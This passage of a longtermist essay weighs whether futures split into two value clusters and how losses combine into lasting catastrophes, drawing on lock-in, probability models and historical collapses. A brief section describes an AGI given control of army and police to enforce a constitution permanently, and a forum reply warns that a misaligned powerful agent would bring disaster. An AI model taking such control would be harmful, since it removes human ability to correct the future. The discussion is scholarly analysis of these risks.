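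The third argument is that the best use of matter and energy may be so much better than the others that nothing else counts for much. It depends on neither convergence nor a ceiling. MacAskill and Assadi use the name "valorium" for whatever produces the most value per unit of resources. For a hedonist, valorium might be the computer hardware that generates the most pleasure per joule. On this view, a civilisation that fills space with valorium has an enormously good future, and doing anything else achieves almost nothing by comparison.

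They put a number on this, claiming that the uses of resources future people are likely to choose, apart from harmful ones and those close to the best, produce on average less than a thousandth as much value per unit of resources as the best uses do.

The evidence on whether some experiences are far better than others is thin and points both ways. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky described the moments before his epileptic seizures in much the same terms. In one preliminary survey, more than half of the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. On the other hand, perceived brightness, loudness and weight grow only with the logarithm of the stimulus, and pleasure may behave similarly. Few people would give up ten years as good as the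 best moments of their lives for three days of the best possible experience followed by a neutral decade, although they should if that experience were more than about a thousand times better than those moments.

Such intuitions may be poor evidence about minds unlike ours. Evolution made agony easy to produce in humans because an animal can lose all its chances of reproducing in a few minutes but can never gain as much that quickly. Other beings might have joys as intense as our worst pains. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic about the claim, which seems right. But they reject one argument for it, that almost every possible arrangement of matter is worthless. People could still make the valuable arrangements on purpose, as they do when they build aircraft.

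If the claim is true, almost no permanent loss is tolerable. Suppose, with invented figures, that humanity has a 5% chance of a future worth 1,000 and a 95% chance of one worth 1. The expected value is about 51. A binding world constitution that guaranteed everyone the common-sense utopia, a future worth 1, would reduce that value by 98%, yet nobody living under it would feel they had lost anything. Fail walls made of permanent arrangements would be rare, because a single arrangement would usually be enough to ruin the future.

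Losses that only lower the odds could still be tolerable. A setback that cut the chance of the best future from 5% to 4% would remove about a fifth of the expected value, and three or four more such setbacks would remove most of the rest. The pattern is the same as with the lost safeguards, but the starting odds are much worse.

### Shared galaxies and uncertain values

MacAskill and Assadi think two further considerations undermine Dichotomy even if one of the three arguments succeeds. One is that different groups may divide up the resources of space. If two groups each take half of the galaxies and only one produces valorium, the future has about half of its possible value. Other divisions give any fraction between none and all of that value. Individuals may likewise divide their wealth, spending part on themselves, part on what is good and part on what they wrongly believe to be good.

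Permanent but tolerable losses are easy to imagine when the future is divided among many groups. Suppose twenty groups each have an equal share and would all use it well. If a sect that builds only temples takes permanent control of one group, 5% of the value is lost and the other 95% is safe. Such losses follow the sum rule, so ten groups would have to fail before half the value was lost.

A reader in the forum discussion replied that very fine division would support Dichotomy after all. With a vast number of independent territories, the good and bad ones would average out, and nearly all futures in which humanity survived would be about equally good. If each territory has a 50% chance of turning out well, the share that does so has a standard deviation of 25 percentage points with four territories and half a point with 10,000. Surviving until the division would then matter most.

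The reply depends on the territories being independent, and they might not be if they all descend from a few founding governments. Even if they are independent, losses before the division can still do harm. If worldwide censorship at the time of settlement reduced every territory's chance of turning out well from 50% to 40%, nearly every future would be worth about 40% of the maximum instead of 50%. With many small territories, this permanent loss of a fifth of the future's value would be almost certain. According to Dichotomy, no present action can move the good cluster like this.

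Nobody knows whether societies converge, whether value has a ceiling, or how good the best uses of resources are. Someone who thinks futures might fall into two clusters by value, but might instead be spread smoothly, should also give some probability to futures in the middle.

MacAskill and Assadi admit that this is too quick. If much more is at stake when Dichotomy is true, that possibility might dominate the calculation even for someone who thinks it unlikely. They consider several ways of putting rival theories of value on one scale, such as assuming that all of them agree on how bad it is to stub a toe. A ceiling on value doesn't raise the stakes on any of these scales. The stakes do rise on the toe scale if the best uses of resources are vastly better than the rest. But then a theory on which the best uses are a hundred thousand times better carries even more weight, and one on which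 they are ten billion times better carries more still. Confidence in these theories is unlikely to fall as fast as their stakes rise, so the expected value grows without limit. MacAskill and Assadi take this as a sign that something is wrong with the method, though they don't offer a better one.

A weaker claim than Dichotomy may be harder to dismiss. In *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, Cotton-Barratt complains that MacAskill and Assadi attack an implausibly strong version. He is more sympathetic to the idea that most lock-ins with predictable long-term effects, if they take humanity away from the best outcomes at all, leave it with less than 10% of the value it would otherwise have had. Losses that large would already be existential catastrophes. He allows exceptions, such as an even split of the universe between a civilisation that uses it well and one that doesn't.

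If Cotton-Barratt is right, fail walls made of lock-ins must be uncommon, because few lock-ins are tolerable enough to be part of one. But he presents his view as an intuition, and it doesn't follow from the fragility of great futures alone. In the five-factor model from *No Easy Eutopia*, if people permanently settle one of the five questions at random when they would otherwise have got it exactly right, the future keeps less than 10% of its value only one time in ten. Real lock-ins may be worse than random, since the people who bring them about may be those least willing to be corrected. Showing this would require an argument about which arrangements are likely to become permanent, and neither side in the exchange provides one.

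### The same bargain fourteen times

The dispute has practical consequences in a case that MacAskill and Assadi call Strong World Government. In this case, advanced bioweapons have given small terrorist groups the ability to kill everyone on Earth. A strong world government would eliminate the 1% risk that they cause extinction in the coming century. It would also lock in more authoritarian control and less cultural and moral diversity, which would make civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times.

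If a future with neither the risk nor the government is worth 1, the expected value is 0.99 if the government is refused and 0.95 if it is accepted. In the earlier formula, the government has an existential impact of +0.01 and a trajectory impact of −0.05, so it does more harm than good. Someone following maxipok would still accept it, because only existential impact matters under that rule.

One such mistake is tolerable. But suppose humanity faces a series of separate 1% risks of extinction and can remove each one by permanently giving up 5% of the remaining value. If it does so every time, the losses follow the product rule.

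| Number of choices | Value left if humanity accepts every time | Expected value if it refuses every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% |
| 5 | 77% | 95% |
| 13 | 51% | 88% |
| 14 | 49% | 87% |
| 45 | 10% | 64% |

These figures are illustrative and don't come from the paper. After fourteen choices, a humanity that accepted the loss every time is certain to have survived and has 49% of the original value. With α at 50%, this counts as an existential catastrophe. A humanity that refused every time has a 13% chance of being extinct and an 87% chance of having lost nothing. People who applied Maxipok to one decision at a time would therefore be certain to cause the existential catastrophe the rule tells them to avoid, even though no single decision would have looked like one.

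People can avoid this without foreseeing the whole series, because anyone who counts trajectory impact will see that the first bargain loses 4% more than it gains. But if each choice removed a 10% risk of extinction for the same loss, accepting all fourteen would be the better policy, since it would leave 49% and refusing them all would leave only 23%. MacAskill and Assadi suggest that major treaties should lapse unless people reauthorise them. A world government on those terms might provide the protection without making the 5% loss permanent.

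Defenders of Maxipok can say that all this takes a rough guide too literally. Bostrom called it "a rule of thumb or a prima facie suggestion" at best, and valued it as a way to keep scarce altruism from going to projects that merely feel good. Cotton-Barratt therefore considers it a "type error" to call Maxipok false, because a heuristic has no truth value and people should judge it by how often it gives good answers compared with other heuristics. People can't learn how to find better actions in general from one example in which it fails. Another forum reader noted that rival governments might agree not to end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values to lock in.

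The Maxipok rule of thumb can also be applied to a whole policy, by choosing the way of handling all fourteen choices that gives the best chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. With α at 50%, this rules out accepting every bargain, which would make catastrophe certain. The safest policy is instead to accept thirteen bargains and refuse one. It carries a 1% risk of extinction and, if humanity survives, leaves 51% of the value, just above the threshold. Refusing all fourteen ranks lower under Maxipok because it carries a 13% risk, yet its expected value is 87%, compared with about 51%. With α at 90%, the policy that Maxipok favors is again to accept all fourteen. Applying the rule to whole policies therefore stops the losses from adding up to an existential catastrophe, but it still allows almost any total loss that falls short of one.

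MacAskill and Assadi would widen the priority to what they call grand challenges, events where people's decisions could change the future's expected value by at least 0.1%. This threshold covers much smaller losses. If a series of losses halves the future's value in fewer than 693 steps, at least one of them must remove 0.1% or more of what remained.

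## Whether losses last long enough to coincide

A country can lose its courts in one century and its free press in the next without ever lacking both at once, as long as it rebuilds the courts before it loses the press. If rebuilding takes two hundred years, the same two losses leave it with neither. Losses spread over time therefore form a fail wall only if the earlier ones last until the later ones occur.

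### A model of failure and repair

Suppose that an open route to a good future closes at rate λ, so that it stays open for 1/λ years on average. People reopen a closed route at rate μ, so it stays closed for 1/μ years on average. In the long run, the fraction of the time that the route is closed is

λ / (λ + μ)

For example, a route that stays open for 100 years and then closed for 10, on average, is closed for 10 years in every 110, or about 9% of the time.

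In the earlier example of a grave moral error, people had five routes to correcting it: elections, courts, persuasion, foreign pressure and emigration. Suppose each route stays open for a century on average and they close independently. The probability that all five are closed at a given moment is the fraction above raised to the fifth power. The table also shows the average time, starting with every route open, until all five are closed at once. The figures are illustrative.

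| Average time to reopen a route | Share of the time one route is closed | Share of the time all five are closed | Average wait until all five are closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 9% | 6 parts in a million | 331,000 years |
| 20 years | 17% | 0.01% | 33,000 years |
| 100 years | 50% | 3% | 850 years |
| 1,000 years | 91% | 62% | 260 years |
| Never | 100% in the end | 100% in the end | 230 years |

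If people reopen a route within about ten years, they will hardly ever lack all five. Taking twenty years instead of ten cuts the average wait before all five are closed at once to a tenth, and taking a thousand years is barely better than never reopening a route. A temporary loss can therefore do nearly as much harm as a permanent one if it lasts much longer than the usual interval between losses.

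Even if all five routes close, they may not stay closed. In the model, people keep reopening routes as before, and with ten-year repairs the first one reopens after two years on average. The closure rules out a good future only if people make an irreversible decision before a route reopens, or if they need one open route to reopen the others. The second possibility seems quite realistic, since people with no vote, courts, free speech, foreign allies or way out have few means of getting any of these back.

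Permanent losses can also combine with temporary ones. Suppose people still reopen most routes in ten years, but one closes for good. The average wait until the other four are all closed is about 38,000 years, compared with 331,000 years when all five can be reopened. The wait falls to 4,700 years if two routes have closed for good, 650 if three have, and 100 if four have. The first permanent closure still leaves a long wait, so it would be reasonable to call it tolerable. After the fourth, a temporary closure of the last route is enough to complete the wall.

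All these figures assume that the two rates never change. Lock-in would reduce the repair rate to almost zero, and some historical evidence suggests that neither rate was constant in the past.

### How a loss could become permanent

A common objection to worrying about anything short of extinction is that its effects will "wash out". Wars end and empires fall, and after enough time the world may look much as it would have anyway. In reply, MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) looks for effects that could easily have gone otherwise, that will last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that change the expected value of the distant future. A series of permanent 5% losses, like the world-government bargains, needs effects of this kind. The losses in a joint failure can be much shorter-lived, because each one only has to last until the others occur.

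MacAskill borrows his definition of lock-in from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A feature of the world becomes locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. Change can continue after lock-in. If the United States rather than China became the dominant power after the arrival of superintelligent AI, its government might later change beyond recognition, but which country became dominant could still have settled a good deal about the future. MacAskill avoids the more obvious definition, a state that nobody can leave, because it excludes cases where rulers could change course but never will.

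MacAskill accepts that civilisation has been in constant flux so far, but compares it to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably before it settles in a slot. He thinks the main causes of flux may be about to disappear. Rulers die, can't choose the next generation's values, and can't build institutions that reliably carry out their wishes after their death. Inventions, disasters, rebellions and foreign rivals then upset whatever they leave behind. He assumes that people now alive have a reasonable chance of seeing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, and that AGI would lead to very rapid technological progress.

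The most detailed mechanism is an AGI that enforces a constitution. A dominant government first trains the AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it. The government then gives the AGI control of the army and police, or designs all military and police robots to obey the constitution and to prevent anyone from building robots that don't. It stores copies of the AGI in many places so that no single accident can destroy it, and reloads the original from time to time to check that the working versions haven't drifted from it. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant, instead of relying on the Supreme Court. Two rival countries could enforce a treaty in the same way if each could verify the other's machines.

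Losses could also last without a constitution. A ruler who never died, or who made digital copies of himself, would not risk a successor with different values, and MacAskill imagines a Stalin whose Politburo, police and army all consist of copies of Stalin. Parents or governments might design new beings, most of them digital, to share prevailing opinions. A dictatorship over such a population might need no secret police, because nobody would want to rebel. People might also edit their own minds. A religious zealot, for example, could make himself unable to doubt his faith.

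At the same time, fewer things might disrupt such arrangements. Once people had invented nearly everything they could, no new technology would overturn the balance of power. A world government would have no rivals, and if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settled them first could keep them indefinitely.

Entrenchment could also begin long before any of this technology existed. Suppose the leaders of a world government can very probably hold power for ten years, and use that time to secure the next twenty, then the next forty, and so on. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether they can rule for ever depends on how fast their risk of losing power shrinks. If the risk is 10% in the first stage and halves at every stage after that, they have about an 81% chance of ruling for ever. If it stays at 10% per stage, they are certain to fall eventually, but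 they still have a 35% chance of lasting ten stages, or about 10,000 years. That would leave plenty of time for their rule to coincide with other losses.

Some customs have lasted for thousands of years without help from technology. The geneticist David Reich has inferred from the DNA of people in India that some groups there have married almost entirely among themselves for several millennia. Ancient Persia, Greece and Rome seem to have had weaker hereditary classes that did not last, so perhaps caste in India wasn't inevitable. Other customs that looked entrenched have ended within a few generations. According to the historian Fabian Drixler, perhaps a third of lives in eastern Japan in the eighteenth century ended in infanticide. By 1850 a typical couple there raised four or five children, and local governments in much of the region offered subsidies to the poor and required most pregnant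 women to register.

In their Forethought paper, MacAskill and Assadi judge lock-in this century to be at least as likely as extinction. In the comments under Hutchinson's *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (2026), MacAskill gives a more than 50% chance that some event before 2100 meaningfully affects the long-term value of civilisation, though his estimate is lower if the effect must also be predictable. He gives a less than 1% chance to an event that stops life from Earth ever spreading to the stars. These are personal judgements, and most of the mechanisms behind them depend on technology that does not yet exist.

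### Doubts about lasting effects

Hutchinson has a strong intuition that the effects of what people do now will fade, often within years and almost always within millennia. She accepts that immortal dictators would be harder to remove, since many dictatorships have ended with the dictator's natural death. But new technology has often upset the balance of power, and advanced AI would bring an unusually rapid burst of it. A regime might therefore have to survive the most disruptive period in history before reaching the calm that MacAskill describes. Hutchinson also doubts that the first settlers in space would keep their advantage, because faster probes launched later might overtake theirs. But she isn't sure how far to trust her intuition, since it comes from a world very unlike the one that would follow superintelligent AI.

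Life on Earth has kept evolving for billions of years without settling into a final arrangement, although some species have changed very little. This is another reason to be cautious about the roulette ball analogy.

Davidmanheim's forum post *but is increasing the value of futures tractable?* (2025) is more about prediction than about whether losses persist. He argues that because societies are so complex, most attempts to improve the distant future would help in some plausible futures and do harm in others, and nobody knows the probabilities. There is little historical evidence that anyone can guide a civilisation over thousands of years. He makes an exception for preventing extinction, where the dangers are better known and people have some idea how to reduce them.

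This objection matters for fail walls because their definition uses expected value. If a change is as likely to improve the future as to damage it, then on present evidence it isn't a loss, however long it lasts. Accepting the objection in full would mean dropping every change whose long-run effect is unclear from any proposed wall, which might include a shift in religion or the rise of one great power over another. The objection has less force against the loss of ways to correct mistakes, because we can expect people to make mistakes, and to do worse if they can't correct them, without knowing which mistakes they will make.

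A reader of the post, tylermjohn, replied that people could build powerful AI agents with stable, well-understood goals, which would then determine the future predictably. Davidmanheim answered that giving an AI well-understood goals is the unsolved problem of AI alignment, and that without much more progress a powerful agent with simple goals would almost guarantee disaster. His objection gives little reason to think the agents' effects would fade, though it does make a good outcome harder to plan. Derek Shiller argued more generally for persistence. He said that past attempts to shape the future failed because successors varied at random and outside events intruded, and that better technology may help people design institutions that withstand both.

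Other replies question whether extinction is as special as the sceptics assume. Ben Millwood pointed out in the comments on Hutchinson's post that preventing extinction this decade has a permanent effect only if the risk later falls very low and stays there. Otherwise humanity dies out somewhat later, and that effect disappears too. People who expect the risk to fall often cite space settlement, because no single disaster could reach every colony. But if distance protects colonists from disaster, it may also protect their ideas and institutions from being displaced.

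MacAskill adds that another civilisation might replace humanity after extinction. In the Forethought essay, he thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would probably build a civilisation eventually. Even if none did, he gives about a 50% chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe. If these replacements were on average as good as humanity, preventing human extinction might be worth about 75% less than people usually suppose.

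Under Greaves's definition, anyone who expects replacements should, oddly, count far fewer permanent losses as tolerable. Suppose the human future is worth 1, and the replacements would supply 0.75 if humanity died out. Extinction would then be a loss of only 0.25. A permanent regime that reduced the value of the human future by a fifth would be a loss of 0.2, because no replacement could move in while the regime held its territory. That is 80% of the loss from extinction, so with α at 50%, the regime alone would already be an existential catastrophe.

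### How past societies recovered

Archaeologists have some evidence on how quickly populations recovered from setbacks. Riris, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, compared 16 regions, from the Arctic to the tropics, over 30,000 years. They used radiocarbon dates from archaeological sites as a rough index of population, assuming that more people leave more remains. For each region they fitted a curve of steady growth and counted a downturn whenever the index fell significantly below it. They found 154 downturns, with a median length of 98 years.

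For each downturn, the study measured how far the index fell and how much of that fall it had recovered by the end. In the median downturn, the index regained about 78% of what it had lost (a recovery score of 0.64 on the study's scale). But 86% of downturns ended with the index still below its starting level, and another downturn often began before it had fully recovered. Losses can accumulate under these conditions, although these populations kept growing in the long run.

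Riris and colleagues also found that populations with more frequent downturns tended to suffer shallower ones and recover better from them. Farmers and herders had the most downturns. This may be because people who live through a crisis learn about their land, build stores or strengthen ties with neighbours, and pass on what worked. If so, each setback in the failure-and-repair model would make the next repair quicker, and a series of tolerable losses would be less dangerous than it would be with constant rates.

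The way they measured frequency weakens this finding somewhat. They divided each downturn's place in the region's sequence by the downturn's length, so a brief downturn late in the record counts as very frequent. Brief downturns may be shallow because the population had less time to fall, in which case some of the association comes from the measure itself. They also left out studies that reported no downturn, and so probably missed some of the most robust populations. For instance, Plunkett and Swindles (2022), in *Bucking the trend*, found that people stayed on a remote upland site in the north of Ireland through the climate swings of the last thousand years.

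Evidence on states points the other way. *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) used survival analysis on premodern states and found that the risk of a state ending rose steeply for about two centuries after its formation, then levelled off. The data covered 324 states, and the pattern was similar in Europe, China and the Americas, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*. Possible causes include growing inequality, environmental damage and institutions that exist mainly to extract wealth.

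States may also take longer to recover as they age. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) describes how Pueblo maize farmers in what is now the southwestern United States went through crises in about 700, 890, 1145 and 1285. In each crisis population fell and violence rose, and each recovery was slower than the one before. Even a modest slowing of this kind would matter a great deal in the model, where doubling the repair time from ten to twenty years made it ten times as common for all five routes to be closed together.

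The end of a state can mean very different things, however. In the main dataset of Kemp (2024), *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, an end date may mark a complete collapse, a change of dynasty, or a change in the form of government, such as Rome's move from republic to empire. Kemp left out the Maya, Minoan Crete and the Indus Valley civilisation, among others, because their dates were too uncertain or it was unclear whether they were states. An earlier study of 42 empires found that an empire was as likely to end at age 20 as at age 200, which is the constant rate that the failure-and-repair model assumes. The Cambridge research centre CSER has since compiled a stricter version of MOROS that counts a state as ended only if it lost its independence for more than 25 years.

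The end of a state was not always a loss, since many premodern states were predatory. Resilience notes that most people were sometimes better off after one fell. The finding that states grew weaker over their first two centuries is mildly reassuring for anyone worried about permanent tyranny, because it is the opposite of lock-in escape velocity, though MacAskill would presumably reply that those rulers did not have AGI.

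### What survivors can learn from recoveries

Past recoveries are weak evidence about the risk of disasters that would leave no survivors. Suppose a civilisation has come through ten worldwide shocks. Its historians would count ten recoveries whether each shock had a 1% or a 50% chance of wiping it out, even though only one in 1,024 such civilisations would survive ten shocks at 50%. Philosophers disagree about whether survival itself is evidence that the shocks were mild, but survivors can't learn the rate of extinction by counting their recoveries.

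This selection effect doesn't hide every kind of permanent loss. People would still be alive under a worldwide dictatorship, so its absence from five thousand years of written history is evidence that such regimes were hard to establish, at least with the technology of the time. Historians also know of many local losses that were never reversed. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 of them. MacAskill recounts in the Forethought essay that the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350.

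The more serious limitation is that past societies rarely had to recover alone. When a region emptied, people from elsewhere could move in, and their remains would count towards the region's recovery in a radiocarbon index. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* describes a computer simulation in which about 30% of states collapsed from within and growing neighbours annexed the rest. The largest empires, which few rivals could successfully invade, all collapsed from within. A world government that collapsed would have no neighbour to take over its territory.

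Most famous recoveries also followed a single kind of loss. The Black Death killed roughly a third to a half of Europe's people in the mid-fourteenth century, and the population took about two centuries to recover, but the plague left fields, tools, towns and books intact. Germany and Japan rebuilt their industries within a couple of decades of 1945, using the engineers and technical knowledge that had survived the war and help from abroad. These cases show that societies can recover from losing people or machines when nearly everything else remains, as one would expect of a tolerable loss.

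No industrial society has had to rebuild without help from another, so there is no comparable record for the exhausted mines. Anyone estimating the chances has to work from what rebuilding would require: how much coal is still within reach of hand tools, how much metal people could salvage from the ruins, and how long the manuals would remain readable.

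## When one loss makes the next more likely

A fail wall requires all of its losses to happen, however long each one lasts. If it consists of five independent losses, each with a 10% chance of happening this century, the chance of all five is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. With ten such losses the chance is 1 in 10 billion, so a wall that requires more independent losses is less of a worry.

The arithmetic is right, and people who fear the collapse of civilisation accept it too. In *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, David Manheim argues that technology is making society steadily more fragile, but he concedes that while failures are uncorrelated, several at once are "vanishingly unlikely". Much therefore depends on whether losses are independent, meaning that one loss doesn't change the probability of another.

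### A cause that several losses share

Engineers face the same problem with backup equipment. If two pressure sensors each fail once in a hundred times, both will fail together only once in ten thousand, provided their failures are independent. But solids may clog the pipe connection they share, or someone may have miscalibrated both. The International Atomic Energy Agency calls multiple failures from a shared root cause "common cause failures".

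In his risk assessment lecture slides, *Common Cause Failures*, Marvin Rausand distinguishes the root cause, which explains why an item failed, from the coupling factor, which explains why several items failed together. Coupling factors are things the items share, such as a design, software, maintenance staff or location. In the earlier example of a grave moral error, censorship could close four of the five routes because they shared a coupling factor, the need for information.

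The simplest and most widely used way to calculate the effect is the beta-factor model. It splits the rate λ at which an item fails into an independent part and a part due to a cause that makes every item fail at once:

λ = λ_independent + λ_common

β = λ_common / λ

β is the fraction of an item's failures that come from the common cause. It is also the probability, once one item has failed, that all the others have failed with it.

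If β is 10%, one percentage point of each loss's 10% probability comes from the common cause. The common cause therefore has a 1% chance of occurring, and if it does, all five losses occur. The chance that five independent causes coincide adds less than 1 in 100,000. This makes the wall about a thousand times more likely than under independence, although each loss is still 10% likely. The table gives approximate results for other values of β, again as an illustration.

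| Share of each loss's probability from a common cause (β) | Chance of all five losses | Chance of all ten losses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 0.5% | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 5% | 1 in 200 | 1 in 200 |
| 10% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

If losses share even a small common cause, a longer list of them gives almost no extra protection. According to Rausand, a checklist in the industrial standard IEC 61508 gives values of β between 0.5% and 5% for the logic units of a safety system, and between 1% and 10% for its sensors and for final elements such as valves. Designers try to keep such equipment separate. Nobody has measured β for courts, elections and newspapers, but these institutions share a population and an economy, so they are probably not much better separated than the equipment is.

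The model is crude because its common cause affects either every item or none, whereas censorship closed only four of the five routes. If censorship has a 1% probability and the fifth route has an independent 10% chance of closing, all five close with a probability of about 1 in 1,000. That is a tenth of the earlier figure but still a hundred times the figure for independent losses.

Even engineers find β hard to estimate, because common cause failures are rare. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) adapts the model for control software, where data are scarce and one component can belong to several groups with different shared causes of failure. Institutions present much the same difficulties. A court, for example, may depend on the same treasury as the election office and on the same newspapers as the voters.

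Under Greaves's definition 4.3, a cause that always produces all five losses is itself the existential catastrophe, so one could object that a wall of this kind is just an ordinary existential risk. That is fair, but people who look only for disasters that seem terminal are unlikely to recognise the risk. Censorship, for example, seems tolerable to someone who hasn't worked out how many routes to a good future depend on information.

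### When each loss raises the odds of the next

Losses can also be linked without a common cause. In a lecture for engineers, Zio (2025) distinguishes outside events such as fires and floods from accident sequences, in which each system's chance of failing depends on whether the previous one failed.

Suppose the five losses can come only in a fixed order, and each doubles the chance of the next until it reaches certainty. The chances are then 10%, 20%, 40%, 80% and 100%, and the probability of the whole series is

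0.1 × 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.0064

or 0.64%. If every stage had stayed at 10%, it would have been 1 in 100,000.

The same figures give the damage that each loss does. Let the future be worth 1 if the series stops before the fifth loss and 0 if it doesn't. The expected value starts at 0.994. The first loss lowers it to 0.936, the second to 0.68 and the third to 0.2. The fourth lowers it to 0, because the fifth is then certain. The first loss removes about 6% of the expected value, and it would be reasonable to call it tolerable. The third removes 71% of what remained. With α at 50%, the third loss is the existential catastrophe, even though two safeguards remain.

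### Fragility, vulnerability and polycrisis

Several writers have proposed ways that losses in real societies might be linked. Manheim starts from Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white or grey, representing technologies with good or mixed effects, but there may be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Manheim suggests that white and grey balls may also be dangerous once enough have been drawn. He proposes that if technological development continues indefinitely, society will become so fragile that a shock large enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain.

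His main example is farming. A family farm once needed the family, a blacksmith and some draft animals, and it could often borrow from a neighbour if something went wrong. A modern farm may need satellite positioning, specialised chips, and remote servers that control its irrigation. Each addition raises yields or cuts costs, but many farms now depend on the same few suppliers. These farms can't easily go back, because they have discarded the old equipment and the people who knew how to use it have retired. Firms also invest too little in resilience, since a firm that fails bears its own losses but not those of everyone who relied on it.

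The paper's only model is a series system, which fails if any one of its independent components fails. With a hundred components that each fail 1% of the time, the system fails 63% of the time. This explains why one supply chain might break often, but it gives no reason to expect many to break at once. Manheim can expect that only if failures become larger or more correlated.

Manheim has some evidence of correlation. Carmakers bought metallic paint from several suppliers to protect themselves, but when the 2011 tsunami in Japan shut down a pigment factory, they found that all those suppliers depended on it. Research on consumer goods, health care and manufacturing firms found that 12% to 13% of their direct suppliers depended on the same suppliers one step further back. These are observations of coupling factors, and the paint shortage was a tolerable loss. The claim that fragility will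 keep growing until civilisation collapses is a conjecture. Manheim lists what would refute it, such as new technologies that make every critical system more robust or better ways to find weaknesses in advance. He also admits that computer networks are robust because engineers designed them that way.

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, object to the field's emphasis on spectacular disasters. Borrowing from the study of natural disasters, they write risk as

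hazard × vulnerability × exposure

A hazard is an outside source of danger, vulnerability is a weakness within society, and exposure is how much the two come into contact. An earthquake is a hazard, but it threatens a city only if the buildings are weak (vulnerability) and the city lies in an earthquake zone (exposure). They argue that if vulnerability or exposure is severe enough, a series of minor hazards could cause an existential catastrophe, which they call a "boring apocalypse". Their examples of vulnerability include centralised power grids, the world's reliance on a few staple crops, and missile forces ready to launch on a warning that may be false.

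Some losses leave a society more vulnerable, which under the formula could make another loss more likely. If each loss doubled the society's vulnerability while hazard and exposure stayed the same, the chance of the next loss would double too, as in the series above. But Liu and colleagues offer a classification with examples. They don't give units for the three quantities or test the multiplication on data. Their claim that small shocks can topple a vulnerable society rests on historians' accounts of past collapses.

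Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues (2024), in *Global polycrisis*, define a global polycrisis as the "causal entanglement of crises in multiple global systems" that significantly worsens humanity's prospects. In their account, a crisis begins when a sudden trigger combines with a slow stress. In the 2008 financial crisis, for example, the stresses included trade in opaque mortgage securities and banks' growing dependence on one another, and the trigger was the collapse of the bank Lehman Brothers. They also picture a system as sitting in a basin of attraction, which stresses make shallower until a modest push can move the system out, perhaps permanently.

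They suggest three main ways in which crises spread between systems. Several systems may suffer the same stress, as when an ageing population strains both hospitals and public finances. One crisis may set off another. Or two crises may make each other worse. For instance, economic turmoil may bring to power nationalist strongmen who deepen it by cutting their countries off from trade.

A shared stress can make several losses much more likely to occur together, even if it never makes any of them certain. Suppose that in one century out of ten the world is under severe stress and each of the five losses has a 55% chance, while in the other nine each has a 5% chance. The average chance of each loss is still 10% per century, but the probability that all five occur in the same century is about 1 in 200. The losses don't have to be simultaneous. Rausand gives the example of gas detectors in a room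 that becomes damp. The damp makes every detector more likely to fail, but the failures may be far apart in time, so people could easily mistake them for unrelated events.

The three pathways come from ecology, where researchers compared thirty kinds of abrupt change in ecosystems. Lawrence and colleagues propose applying them to world politics. They document how connected the world has become, noting, for example, that air freight grew sixfold between 1980 and 2020. They infer from the number of recent crises that crises are becoming synchronised, but acknowledge that exactly how they are connected remains unclear. They also criticise the World Economic Forum's maps of global risks, which are based on surveys of business leaders and experts and show only which risks tend to appear together.

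Other work on escalation also relies on expert judgement. *What could go wrong?*, a review of attempts to list possible catastrophes, describes a United Nations report that surveyed and consulted experts about 302 hazards and selected ten that seemed especially able to escalate into a global catastrophe. It also summarises a 2025 review by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks it would be hard for a single disaster to kill everyone because people could nearly always hold out somewhere. He worries more that failures of power and food supply would leave the survivors less able to withstand the next catastrophe.

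### The end of the Late Bronze Age

Around 1200 BC, several states of the eastern Mediterranean collapsed within a few decades. The palaces of Mycenaean Greece fell, the Hittite Empire in what is now Turkey ended, and attackers destroyed towns along the Syrian coast. Lawrence and colleagues count this among past regional polycrises. *Climate, peace, and conflict—past and present*, a review of research on climate and war, notes that the raids and political collapses took place as the climate turned cooler and drier. *Earliest millet cultivation reflects steppe connections, dietary flexibility, and resilience* lists drought, population movements, unstable trade and earthquakes as possible contributors to the collapse in mainland Greece.

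The best-dated of these stresses is a drought in the Hittite heartland. In *Severe multi-year drought coincident with Hittite collapse around 1198–1196 bc*, Manning, Kocik and colleagues (2023) examined juniper timbers from about 18 trees at Gordion, some 230 km west of the Hittite capital, Hattusa. Junipers there grow narrower rings in dry years. At a weather station near the site, 6.25% of the years from 1929 to 2009 had less than 250 mm of rain, roughly the minimum for growing cereals, so Manning and colleagues treated the narrowest 6.25% of ancient rings as signs of probable harvest failure. Such years occurred consecutively only once between about 1270 and 1135 BC, for three years around 1198–1196 BC, give or take three years.

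Farmers in the region stored enough to survive one bad year, but rarely three. Hattusa was far from the sea, and carrying grain there overland in bulk was impractical. Manning and colleagues suggest that hunger weakened the army and the tax base, encouraged fighting over food and widened political divisions. Several texts from the period mention famine or grain shortages in Hittite lands, and some hint that ports such as Ugarit held back shipments. It now seems that the royal administration emptied Hattusa before it burned, although archaeologists used to think that invaders had destroyed the city.

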